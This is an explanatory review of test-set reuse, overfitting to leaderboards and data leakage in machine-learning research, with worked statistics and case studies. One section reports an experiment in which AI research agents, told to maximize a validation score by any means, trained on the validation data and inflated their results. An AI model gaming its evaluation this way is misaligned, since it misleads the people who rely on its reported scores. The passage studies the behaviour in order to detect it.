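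In practice the Ladder does far better than its limit, because random rules seldom beat the best score so far. Even if any improvement counts, 1,000 random rules would set a new best only about 7.5 times on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000). The attacker therefore learns which seven or eight rules did well, and a majority vote among those rules scores only about 52%.

A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition begins, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the step from the submissions' losses. A submission must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in loss between the two and n is the number of test cases. They call this rule heuristic because it treats the submissions as independent of the test data. In an attack on 4,000 test labels, the error it reported stayed within the range expected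 for random guesses.

Withholding scores did little harm to an ordinary competition. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to replay 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the only change among the top ten in the final ranking was that sixth and eighth places swapped. The contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so this result doesn't show how well the Ladder protects against it. Participants can weaken that protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

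### If the message is short, the gap is small

The Ladder works because it reveals little, and a simple theorem makes this precise. Suppose the final model depends on the test data only through a message, such as the list of answers the analyst received. If the message can take M different values, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the final model's test error and its true error is at most

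√(log(2M/δ)/(2n)).

This is the formula for models fixed in advance, with the number of possible messages in place of the number of models. The proof holds everything except the test data constant, including the training data and the random seeds. Each possible message then leads to one particular model, so someone could in principle have written down all M models beforehand. The limit for fixed models therefore covers all of them, including the one the analyst ends up with. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states the theorem in this form and credits it to Dwork and colleagues.

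A message of b bits has 2^b possible values. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a gap of 2.3 points for ten bits, about the same as for 1,000 fixed models. The majority vote used 1,000 bits, one for each rule, to record whether that rule scored above or below 50%. For 1,000 bits, the theorem allows a gap of 18.7 points, and the actual gap was 10 points.

Bertran and colleagues apply the theorem to a stricter Ladder that they used with AI research agents. After each submission, the agent learns only whether the model beat the previous best. The first model always counts as an improvement. When the j-th improvement occurs, the improvements between it and the first can have occurred in at most C(T − 1, j − 1) patterns, where T is the number of submissions allowed and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

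The table applies this to 50 submissions, 5,000 test cases and at most seven improvements. The limits all hold at the same time with 95% probability, because each uses a seventh of δ = 0.05.

| Improvement | Possible patterns | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

If the agent saw exact scores, each of the 50 answers could take 5,001 values, and the same theorem would allow a gap of about 21 points. For classifiers whose accuracy is far from 50%, a sharper inequality can cut the gaps in the table by up to half.

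The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a long message doesn't mean the analyst has overfitted. The analyst could see thousands of exact scores and make little use of them.

### Systems that promote their own improvements

Some AI systems now propose changes to their own code, prompts or settings, test them on a fixed benchmark and keep the ones that score better. A change can win by luck because it was the best of several candidates, because the system has run many rounds of tests, or because earlier results on the same benchmark shaped it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present a method called REUSE that controls all three. In each round it proceeds as follows:

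1. The system proposes K candidates. It may use separate development data and the decisions from earlier rounds, but it never sees benchmark scores.
2. For each candidate, REUSE finds the benchmark tasks on which exactly one of the candidate and the current version succeeds. If the candidate is no better, it should win each of these with a probability of at most one half.
3. REUSE calculates how likely the candidate's number of wins would be under that assumption. The candidate passes if this probability is below a set level.
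4. REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain, if there is one, and tells the system only which candidate it promoted.

The level comes from counting histories. If q promotions took place before round t, they could have occurred in C(t − 1, q) combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time. Each history leads to K new candidates. To keep the total probability of any false promotion below α, each candidate gets the level

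α / [t(t + 1) · (q + 1)(q + 2) · C(t − 1, q) · K^(q+1)].

The first two factors in the denominator ensure the levels add up to no more than α over all rounds and all numbers of promotions. So, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

The evidence required to promote a candidate rises quickly. With eight candidates per round and α = 0.05, a first-round candidate whose results differ from the current version's on 400 tasks must do better on about 230 of them. In round 100, after three promotions, a candidate that differs on the same number of tasks must do better on about 280. Small but real improvements will fail such a test.

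Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a data set of forest types. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the researchers measured true improvement on 50,000 separate cases. With 2,000 benchmark cases, always promoting the candidate with the largest apparent gain led to 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of its promotions. REUSE made 96 promotions, none of them false. The final classifiers had true gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, so REUSE made individual promotions more reliable but didn't produce a better classifier.

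The experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary, because a standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests and ignores adaptivity, also made no false promotions. Bonferroni's true gain was only 2.35 points with 2,000 cases, but it reached 6.90 with 10,000. It is also unclear why REUSE did so much better on the smaller benchmark, since with eight candidates tested in each round, its significance level after the first promotion is always stricter than Bonferroni's. The experiment may have used a variant that Sun and colleagues describe, in which the system picks one candidate on development data and REUSE tests only that one, which makes the level much less strict.

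### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder limits what a team can learn because a single score can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times. Many benchmarks now report several criteria, such as different tasks, safety and cost, and users weigh them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

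Suppose three models have errors of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third beats both by at least 0.3. Each new model is therefore the best so far under some weighting, although the third would not be with equal weights. The number of models that can successively beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and each new best result reveals something about the test data.

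Allouah and Duchi ask how large a test set must be to report the best score so far accurately for any weighting a user requests, after k adaptive submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the answer is of order log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, it is of order √k, which is as bad as having to answer every adaptive question accurately. (Exact scores are worse still, since the majority vote forces the test set to grow in proportion to k. Adding suitable noise to the answers brings this down to √k.)

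Increasing the number of submissions, k, from 1,000 to a million doubles log k from 7 to 14, but raises √k from 32 to 1,000. The √k rate still applies even if the leaderboard only names the approximate winner for each weighting. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, reaching that rate takes far more criteria, about as many as there are submissions. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it can't be used to determine whether five or ten criteria are already too many.

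Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria to see what can happen at realistic sizes. They took two models that tend to fail on different questions and made thousands of random rules for choosing which one answers each question. They then used majority vote to combine the rules that looked good. The final entry counted as a false winner if it ranked above all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

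The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a submission's results on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials with Pareto feedback and 49% with single-score feedback. The single-score rate varied widely across benchmarks, from under 1% to 76%.

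The 49% comes from a test that counted any new record, however small the improvement, so it doesn't show a failure of the Ladder as Blum and Hardt designed it. On one of the benchmarks, when Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced it further but also hid some real improvements. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the same problem.

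## How much has test-set reuse distorted reported results?

Where researchers could isolate the effect of test-set reuse in ordinary research, it usually inflated scores by less than two points and rarely changed which model ranked first. The exceptions are mostly small test sets and comparisons in which only one competitor tuned on the test data. By contrast, a majority vote of random guesses can inflate a score by ten points.

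### New test sets for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labeled photographs, with ten and a thousand classes. Researchers had compared image classifiers on them for nearly a decade, tuning each new model against the same test images. (For ImageNet, these are the 50,000 images of the official validation set, which most papers use as a test set.)

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new CIFAR-10 test images to check whether reported scores held up on new data. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they did the same for ImageNet and tested more models on CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on 2,000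 new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on 10,000 new ImageNet images.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best model) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
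| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Later papers sometimes cite these drops as proof that reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause. They split the drop for a given model into three parts:

original score − new score = (original score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score),

where A is the model's true accuracy on images from the original source and B its true accuracy on images collected the new way. The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is the effect of a shift in the data, and the third is chance error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images.

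Researchers cannot separate the effect of test-set reuse from that of a shift in the data by testing a single model, but comparing many models helps. The newer models lost the least accuracy on the new images, and the ranking hardly changed. If reuse had caused the losses, the newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same original images. Each point of accuracy gained on the original images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images.

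Harder images are enough to explain why these gains exceed one point. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Suppose the new images are harder by a fixed amount on average and vary as much in difficulty as the old ones. Then Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, falls by the same amount for every classifier. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.449 for the best model and 0.447 for random features, so a single increase in difficulty accounts for both the best model's 2.9-point drop in accuracy and the 12.5-point drop for random features. On ImageNet it fell by 0.36 for PNASNet and 0.31 for AlexNet. This difference could reflect about 1.5 points of extra inflation in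 PNASNet's score, but a wider spread of difficulty among the new images would have the same effect.

Recht and colleagues concede that their results can't rule out the possibility that reuse raised every model's score by about the same amount. That would be surprising for models with such different tuning histories, but finding out would require new images that truly come from the original source.

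### How the new ImageNet images came to be harder

Recht and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers look at each candidate image. They recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of the intended class. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
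|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The drops of 11 to 14 points were measured on the test set in the first row. All three sets contain correctly labeled images, but average accuracy differs by up to 14 points among them, which is more than the drop itself.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found out why the new images were harder than the old ones even though their selection frequencies had been matched. A frequency based on ten workers is noisy, and the pool of candidates contained more ambiguous images than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have got it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same frequency.

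They compare this to matching coins. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and the coins in another pile are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. The two groups now have identical records, but the coins from the second pile are still fair. The same bias inflates the winning configuration's score, and here it made a test set too hard.

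A simplified version of their model gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a lower mean, in the pool. If n workers rate each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, 29% of the matched set resembles the unfiltered pool.

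When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image again, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier ratings, the new images had scored slightly higher. Correcting for this mismatch explained all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The rest could come from reuse, from other differences between the images, or from both. Unless some other difference made the new images easier, reuse therefore inflated ImageNet scores by about five points at most, and possibly not at all.

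### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because the organizer usually divides one test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. If contestants have overfitted the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

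Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the public and private test sets of 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two percentage points and went in either direction about equally often, as would happen by chance. Each of the five competitions with larger gaps had a visible defect. One didn't split its public and private test data randomly, another had only 90 public test cases, two had private sets of 100 and 209 cases, and the last had about 4,000 recordings from seven people.

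Overfitting should be worst among the leading submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% by public score. In two of the four most popular accuracy competitions, this group's public and private scores differed by about one point. The public scores were higher in one of these, a contest on insurance purchases. The private scores were higher in the other, a speech recognition contest, even though contestants had made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public test cases.

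The most popular of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. On coin-flip labels, a majority-vote attack using that many random rules would score about 62%, 12 points above its true accuracy. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the gap between public score and true accuracy to 0.5 points. The top submissions showed little sign of overfitting, so the contestants' scores were much closer to those expected from models fixed in advance than to those expected from the attack.

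Roelofs and colleagues found traces of a small effect. They calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In the four competitions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among the teams' first submissions, as one would expect from reuse. But with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. The researchers suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set and leave open whether regression competitions are equally robust.

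### Tuning 36,000 models on test data

Neither study observed how people had used the test scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, controlled this by breaking the rule on purpose:

1. Draw a random split into training, validation and test data, with validation and test sets of equal size.
2. Train 30 randomly chosen configurations of a model.
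3. Pick the configuration with the highest validation accuracy and the one with the highest test accuracy.
4. Compare the test accuracies of the two.

They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, which required training 36,000 models. The table gives the gain from tuning on the test set, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Average gain | Range over the eight models |
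|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D (synthetic signals) | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

On every benchmark, the average gain was between half and one standard error of a single accuracy score.

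The configuration picked on the test set has the highest test accuracy of the 30 by definition, so the gain in this experiment can't be negative. Fregonara and colleagues' finding of overfitting in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark is therefore unsurprising, and only the size of the gain is informative.

The design is a good way to measure that size. The validation and test sets are equally large and come from the same random split, so the two picks are equally good models on average. The validation pick's test score is also unbiased. The average gain is therefore entirely optimism, whereas the increase of 0.040 in Roth's benchmark mixed optimism with real improvement. Results on the 2,000 newer CIFAR-10 images are consistent with this. Configurations tuned on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy there, and those tuned on test data averaged 86.12%.

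### Is it harmless if everyone does it?

Researchers tune models on the same data they use to report results. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its results on the same validation data. The official ImageNet example for the software library PyTorch keeps whichever version of a model scores best on the validation images.

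Fregonara and colleagues argue that results tuned on the test set are still useful for comparing models, as long as everyone tunes in the same way. When they tuned all eight models on the test set, the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the whole ranking was unchanged on three. On each of the other two, MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Those pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, respectively. A researcher who has to compare a new method with published results tuned this way could then tune on the test set too, and say so.

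This argument holds only if tuning helps every model about equally. Each model in the experiment got 30 configurations, but in published work researchers often tune their own new method more than its rivals. If the gain grows with the number of configurations like the expected maximum of that many normal draws, the average gain of 1.8 points on RTE would be about 0.7 points with three configurations and 2.2 with 100. The two best models on RTE, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, were 0.54 points apart, so unequal searches could easily reverse their ranking.

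Even with equal searches, the weakest model on RTE gained 2.81 points and the strongest 1.26. Their order didn't change because they were more than 14 points apart. Unequal gains could change the order of closely matched methods, as they did in Cawley and Talbot's study, where the "median" protocol favored one of three practically tied classifiers.

The search was also random, so no score influenced which configuration was tried next. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimization or repeated manual tuning could produce larger gains. Their results support the narrow claim that picking the best of 30 random configurations does little harm to a ranking when every competitor does the same and the models differ by more than the noise.

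### When only one competitor does it

When one model in the same experiment was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. On MNIST-1D, the third-best model would have moved into first place, with 64.75% against 64.59% for the true leader.

According to Fregonara and colleagues, Koleiev and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned a single model on the test data from real leaderboards, and it reached the top ranks. The leaderboards rank models that predict how drugs are absorbed, broken down and excreted, and how toxic they are.

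A competitor can gain a similar advantage without seeing a test case. On Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reports that some companies could test several private variants and choose which results to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, while a company that entered a single model would get no such boost. The bias comes from choosing which score to publish, so it occurs even if every variant is scored on fresh votes. Scoring the chosen variant again on new votes would remove it.

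### AI research agents

AI agents can now run hundreds of experiments against one validation set, which makes them a severe test of reuse. Bertran and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification, language modeling and predicting income from census data. An agent could train models and see their validation scores, but not the validation data. The researchers also scored the agent's models on holdout data it could never access. The validation and holdout results stayed close throughout the search on all eight tasks.

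Bertran and colleagues suspected that the agents' successful strategies were simple enough to describe in a few words, and tested this as follows:

1. Each time an agent reached a new best validation score, a second agent summarized its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. A third agent received this summary and the training data, but no code, no scores and no validation data.
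3. It trained a model from the summary, and the researchers compared the result with the original.

The third agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 such checkpoints. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Agents that received no summary did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one language-modeling run, 16 tokens were enough to convey a strategy with about 30 non-standard choices, but results were much worse with eight, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

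The 5% margin allows a model with 94% accuracy to lose 4.7 points, so the test could miss inflation of the size that Fregonara and colleagues measured. The direct comparison with holdout data is stronger evidence. In runs where the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, the validation and holdout accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

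Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation score by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and on two they added wrong labels. The agents responded by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. None of these 38 results could be reproduced from a summary, even one of 128 tokens. Reproduction also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so such a failure is a good warning sign of overfitting but not proof.

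This second experiment provides little evidence about ordinary reuse, because the agents trained on the validation cases rather than only reacting to scores. A language model may also have been trained on public benchmark data, which could give it information about the validation set that no limit on scores or summaries would block.

### Why have the effects been so mild?

Models make similar mistakes, which may explain why test-set reuse hasn't distorted results more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, versus the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. With this much overlap, scores differ less by chance, so picking the highest scorer inflates its reported accuracy less.

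Two classifiers with accuracy p whose scores have correlation ρ differ in correctness on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the cases. With an average accuracy of 75.6% and a difference on 15% of the images, ρ is about 0.59. By the formula for correlated scores, the selection bias among equally good models is then √(1 − 0.59), or 64%, of what it would be with independent errors, so similarity removes about a third of the bias. The reduction is almost the same for a set of CIFAR-10 models from an automated search that agreed on 97.5% of the images, because models with 97% accuracy would agree on most images even if their errors were independent.

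The paper expresses the benefit as the number of models that researchers can safely test. With 50,000 images and a permitted error of one point, the standard limit for models fixed in advance allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. This fourfold increase is a small gain because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models. For the same number of models, the permitted error would shrink by only about 4%. The protection disappears if the candidates make unrelated errors, like the random rules in the majority vote. It should also be weaker when researchers deliberately combine models that fail on different cases.

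Having more classes also makes overfitting harder. In the worst case that Feldman and colleagues analyzed, going from two classes to ImageNet's thousand lowers the limit on the bias by a factor of about 22. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) has since determined how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, submissions and test cases. But Feldman and colleagues' analysis assumes an analyst who knows nothing about the labels. The best ImageNet model in the 2019 replication had the right class among its top five guesses for 96% of the original images, so an analyst who considered only those five would find overfitting much easier. The number of classes also can't explain why the Kaggle competitions scored by AUC, a measure for two classes, showed so little overfitting.

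The agents' results support a third explanation, that successful strategies are short. If a few familiar choices describe the final model, it can't contain much detail from the test set. The formal guarantee is weak, though, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, a 32-token summary still allows a gap of 19 points. A short description also doesn't prevent a small bias. Naming one of 30 configurations takes only five bits, yet choosing among 30 added 1.8 points on RTE. This explanation should fail when the final model contains many details fitted to test scores, such as hundreds of weights for combining models, or when someone trains on the test cases.

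The size of the test set probably matters more than any of these. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, the average gain fell from 1.80 points with 509 test cases to 0.12 with 11,040. Most of the Kaggle outliers were based on very few cases or very few people. The hospital team is sorting 60 test patients into two classes, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 5 points. If the gain is again between half and one standard error, choosing the best of 30 configurations on those patients would inflate the reported accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points.

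## How common are these errors in published work, and how are they prevented?

Nobody knows what share of published results leakage has inflated, but researchers have found it in many fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had checked their own fields for such errors and found leakage in a total of 294 papers from 17 fields. Their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, covers 648 papers from 30 fields, based on 41 reviews.

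### Why 648 papers is not a rate

Kapoor and Narayanan's count can't be turned into a percentage because they did not draw a sample of papers. They could not search systematically because different fields have different names for the same mistakes, and they call their result a lower bound. Most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, where many errors are hidden. The count also depends on which fields have checked their work. Most of the fields on the list are medical, and AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work.

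Twenty of the 41 reviews give the number of papers they examined. Together, they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. But the share ranges from 15% in a review of 122 neuroimaging papers to 100% in two smaller reviews. One review of 171 law papers accounts for 156 of the 560 cases. Reviewers may also have chosen topics where they already suspected problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan's broad definition of leakage includes studies with no test data, features that wouldn't be available at prediction time, and test cases from the wrong population. Sixteen of the 41 reviews mention preprocessing or feature selection on training and test data together. At least seven of the 20 *Science* papers that Moscovich and Rosset checked did this. None of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types is specifically about choosing a model by its test score, so their list shows little about how common that error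 is.

An even broader measure gives a higher figure. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) judged the evaluation in 164 of 169 studies to be at high risk of bias. Their appraisal also covers the choice of patients, predictors and outcomes, so a study can be at high risk without any leakage.

Program code allows a more systematic count. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, wrote a program that searches for leaks in notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. They ran it on 107,603 public notebooks that use common machine learning software. It reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them:

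- 18.5% scored models repeatedly on the same data and had no untouched test set
- 12.3% preprocessed training and test data together
- 6.5% trained on some of the cases used for scoring.

The program misses some leaks. Yang and colleagues found leaks in 40 of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand. The rate was 33% for homework and 16% for tutorials, whose mistakes readers may copy. However, public notebooks are a poor guide to published papers. In experiments with some of the notebooks, the leaks often made little or no difference to accuracy.

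### Predicting civil wars

Some leaks overturn a paper's main conclusion. Several political scientists had reported that complex models such as random forests predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 studies that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and only those four claimed a clear advantage for complex models.

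One of the four studies had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others had incorrectly reused a data set with filled-in values, and the last had used proxies for the outcome as features. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the studies. In the other, their AUC advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

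Such large effects are surprising for imputation, since filling in medians made almost no difference in Sharma's comparison. They may occur because many imputation methods predict a missing value from all the other columns. If those columns include the outcome, the filled-in value carries information about the label, which makes the imputation a form of supervised preprocessing.

Twelve studies are too few to estimate a rate. But leaks produce impressive results, so a new method that far outperforms older ones deserves an especially careful check. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found these four errors by reading the papers alone.

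They also found that nine of the 12 studies reported no significance test or margin of error when comparing models. One of the 12 had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the others it was compared with.

### A blood test for preterm birth

In 2016, Heng and colleagues reported that the activity of eight genes in a pregnant woman's blood helped predict spontaneous preterm birth. In *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data, which came from 165 women in Calgary. They looked for genes whose activity differed between women who gave birth early and women who didn't, then trained models on those genes.

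| Analysis | Logistic regression, AUC | Neural network, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Genes selected before the split | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Genes selected inside each training set | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Tested on 98 women in Detroit | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The leaky analysis made the test look promising and the neural network look much better than logistic regression. Both impressions disappeared when Hornaday and colleagues selected the genes correctly.

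The first row of the table comes from their own mistake. In an earlier manuscript, they had selected genes before splitting the data, and they learned of the leak only when a reviewer pointed it out. They think the 2016 study "may have been" affected in the same way, but they haven't shown that it was. There are other possible reasons its result didn't hold up. When they remeasured seven of the eight genes in stored blood from the same group of women, two were undetectable in most samples.

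### A workflow that keeps the test patients out

The hospital team, with its 300 patients and 30 configurations, can avoid these errors by working in the following order:

```
train, test = split(patients, test_size=60)    # before anything else

pipeline = [impute, scale, encode, select_features, oversample, classify]

best  = search(pipeline, configurations, train, folds=10)
model = fit(pipeline, best, train)             # no changes after this line

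result = score(model, test)                    # once
report(result, interval(result), number_of_configurations)
```

The pipeline is a single object containing every step that learns from data. In each turn of the search, the software fits all the steps on nine folds and applies them unchanged to the tenth, except for oversampling, which it skips when scoring.

One misplaced line is enough to cause a leak:

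```
patients = select_features(patients)           # uses the test patients' labels
train, test = split(patients, test_size=60)
```

The rest of the code can stay the same and will look correct. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a line like this raises the apparent accuracy on random data from about 50% to 76%. Such a line is hard to spot in long programs. In the notebooks with preprocessing leakage, it was on average 293 lines away from where the code used the training data.

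Before scoring the test patients, the team should write down which configuration it chose and how many it tried, including any it tried informally and dropped. If the model then classifies 48 of the 60 patients correctly, the team reports an accuracy of 80%, with an approximate 95% interval from 70% to 90%. The team reports the result even if it is disappointing, because revising the model in response would turn the test set into validation data.

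A team with too few patients for a separate test set can use nested cross-validation instead, but this makes the confidence interval harder to calculate. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. Roth found that leaving out this division raised the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 55% to about 87%.

A pipeline doesn't stop an analyst from scoring several models on the test set and keeping the best. Roth's *Grammar* describes software that does, with a final scoring function that works only once for each test set. Its training function also rejects any data that didn't come from the software's splitting function. An analyst can still get around these rules by starting a new session and splitting the data again, or by changing the features before the split. Roth leaves open whether the software reduces errors in practice.

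### Shuffling the labels

An analyst can test a whole procedure by destroying the signal on purpose:

1. Assign the labels to the cases at random, before any processing.
2. Rerun everything, including feature selection, the search and the final scoring.
3. Repeat this many times and average the scores.

With shuffled labels, no model can predict the outcome, so the average AUC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher average means the procedure leaks or reports a biased score. Shuffling the labels detects supervised feature selection, target encoding and oversampling done before the split. It also detects the upward bias in a winning configuration's cross-validation score, which will average above 0.5 even without leakage.

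When Hornaday and colleagues shuffled the labels and ran their corrected analysis, the neural network easily fit the noise, with an AUC of 0.80 on its training data. Its AUC on the test data was 0.49, close to chance, as it should be in a sound evaluation with shuffled labels.

The analyst has to shuffle the labels before selecting features. If the analyst selects features using the real labels and then shuffles, the selected features have no relation to the new labels, so the average score will be near 0.5 and the leak will go unnoticed.

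Even a correct label-shuffling check can miss several problems. Preprocessing that doesn't use the labels leaves accuracy near 50% on balanced data without signal, whether or not it leaks, so the check may not reveal a step that distorts the score on the real data. If the data contain duplicate records, shuffling gives the copies unrelated labels, so memorizing one copy no longer helps predict the other. Shuffling also breaks the link between the outcome and any feature that stands in for it, like those in the civil-war study. Finally, rerunning the code can't reproduce the choices a person made after looking at earlier test scores.

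The check takes a lot of computing, since the workflow above needs 301 fits and 100 shuffles would need about 30,000. A few shuffles are not enough on small data sets, because a single score can be far from 0.5 by chance. The size of the excess over 0.5 is also a poor guide to the inflation in the real score, because the same leak adds less when the signal is strong.

### Programs that look for leaks

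Static analysis examines code without running it. Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025), in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, treat a program as free of leakage if changing one row of the input can affect the training data or the test data, but never both. For each table in a program, their tool tracks which rows of which file it came from and whether the code has normalized or averaged them. It raises an alarm if the training and test rows overlap, or if they come from the same file and the code has normalized or averaged either set.

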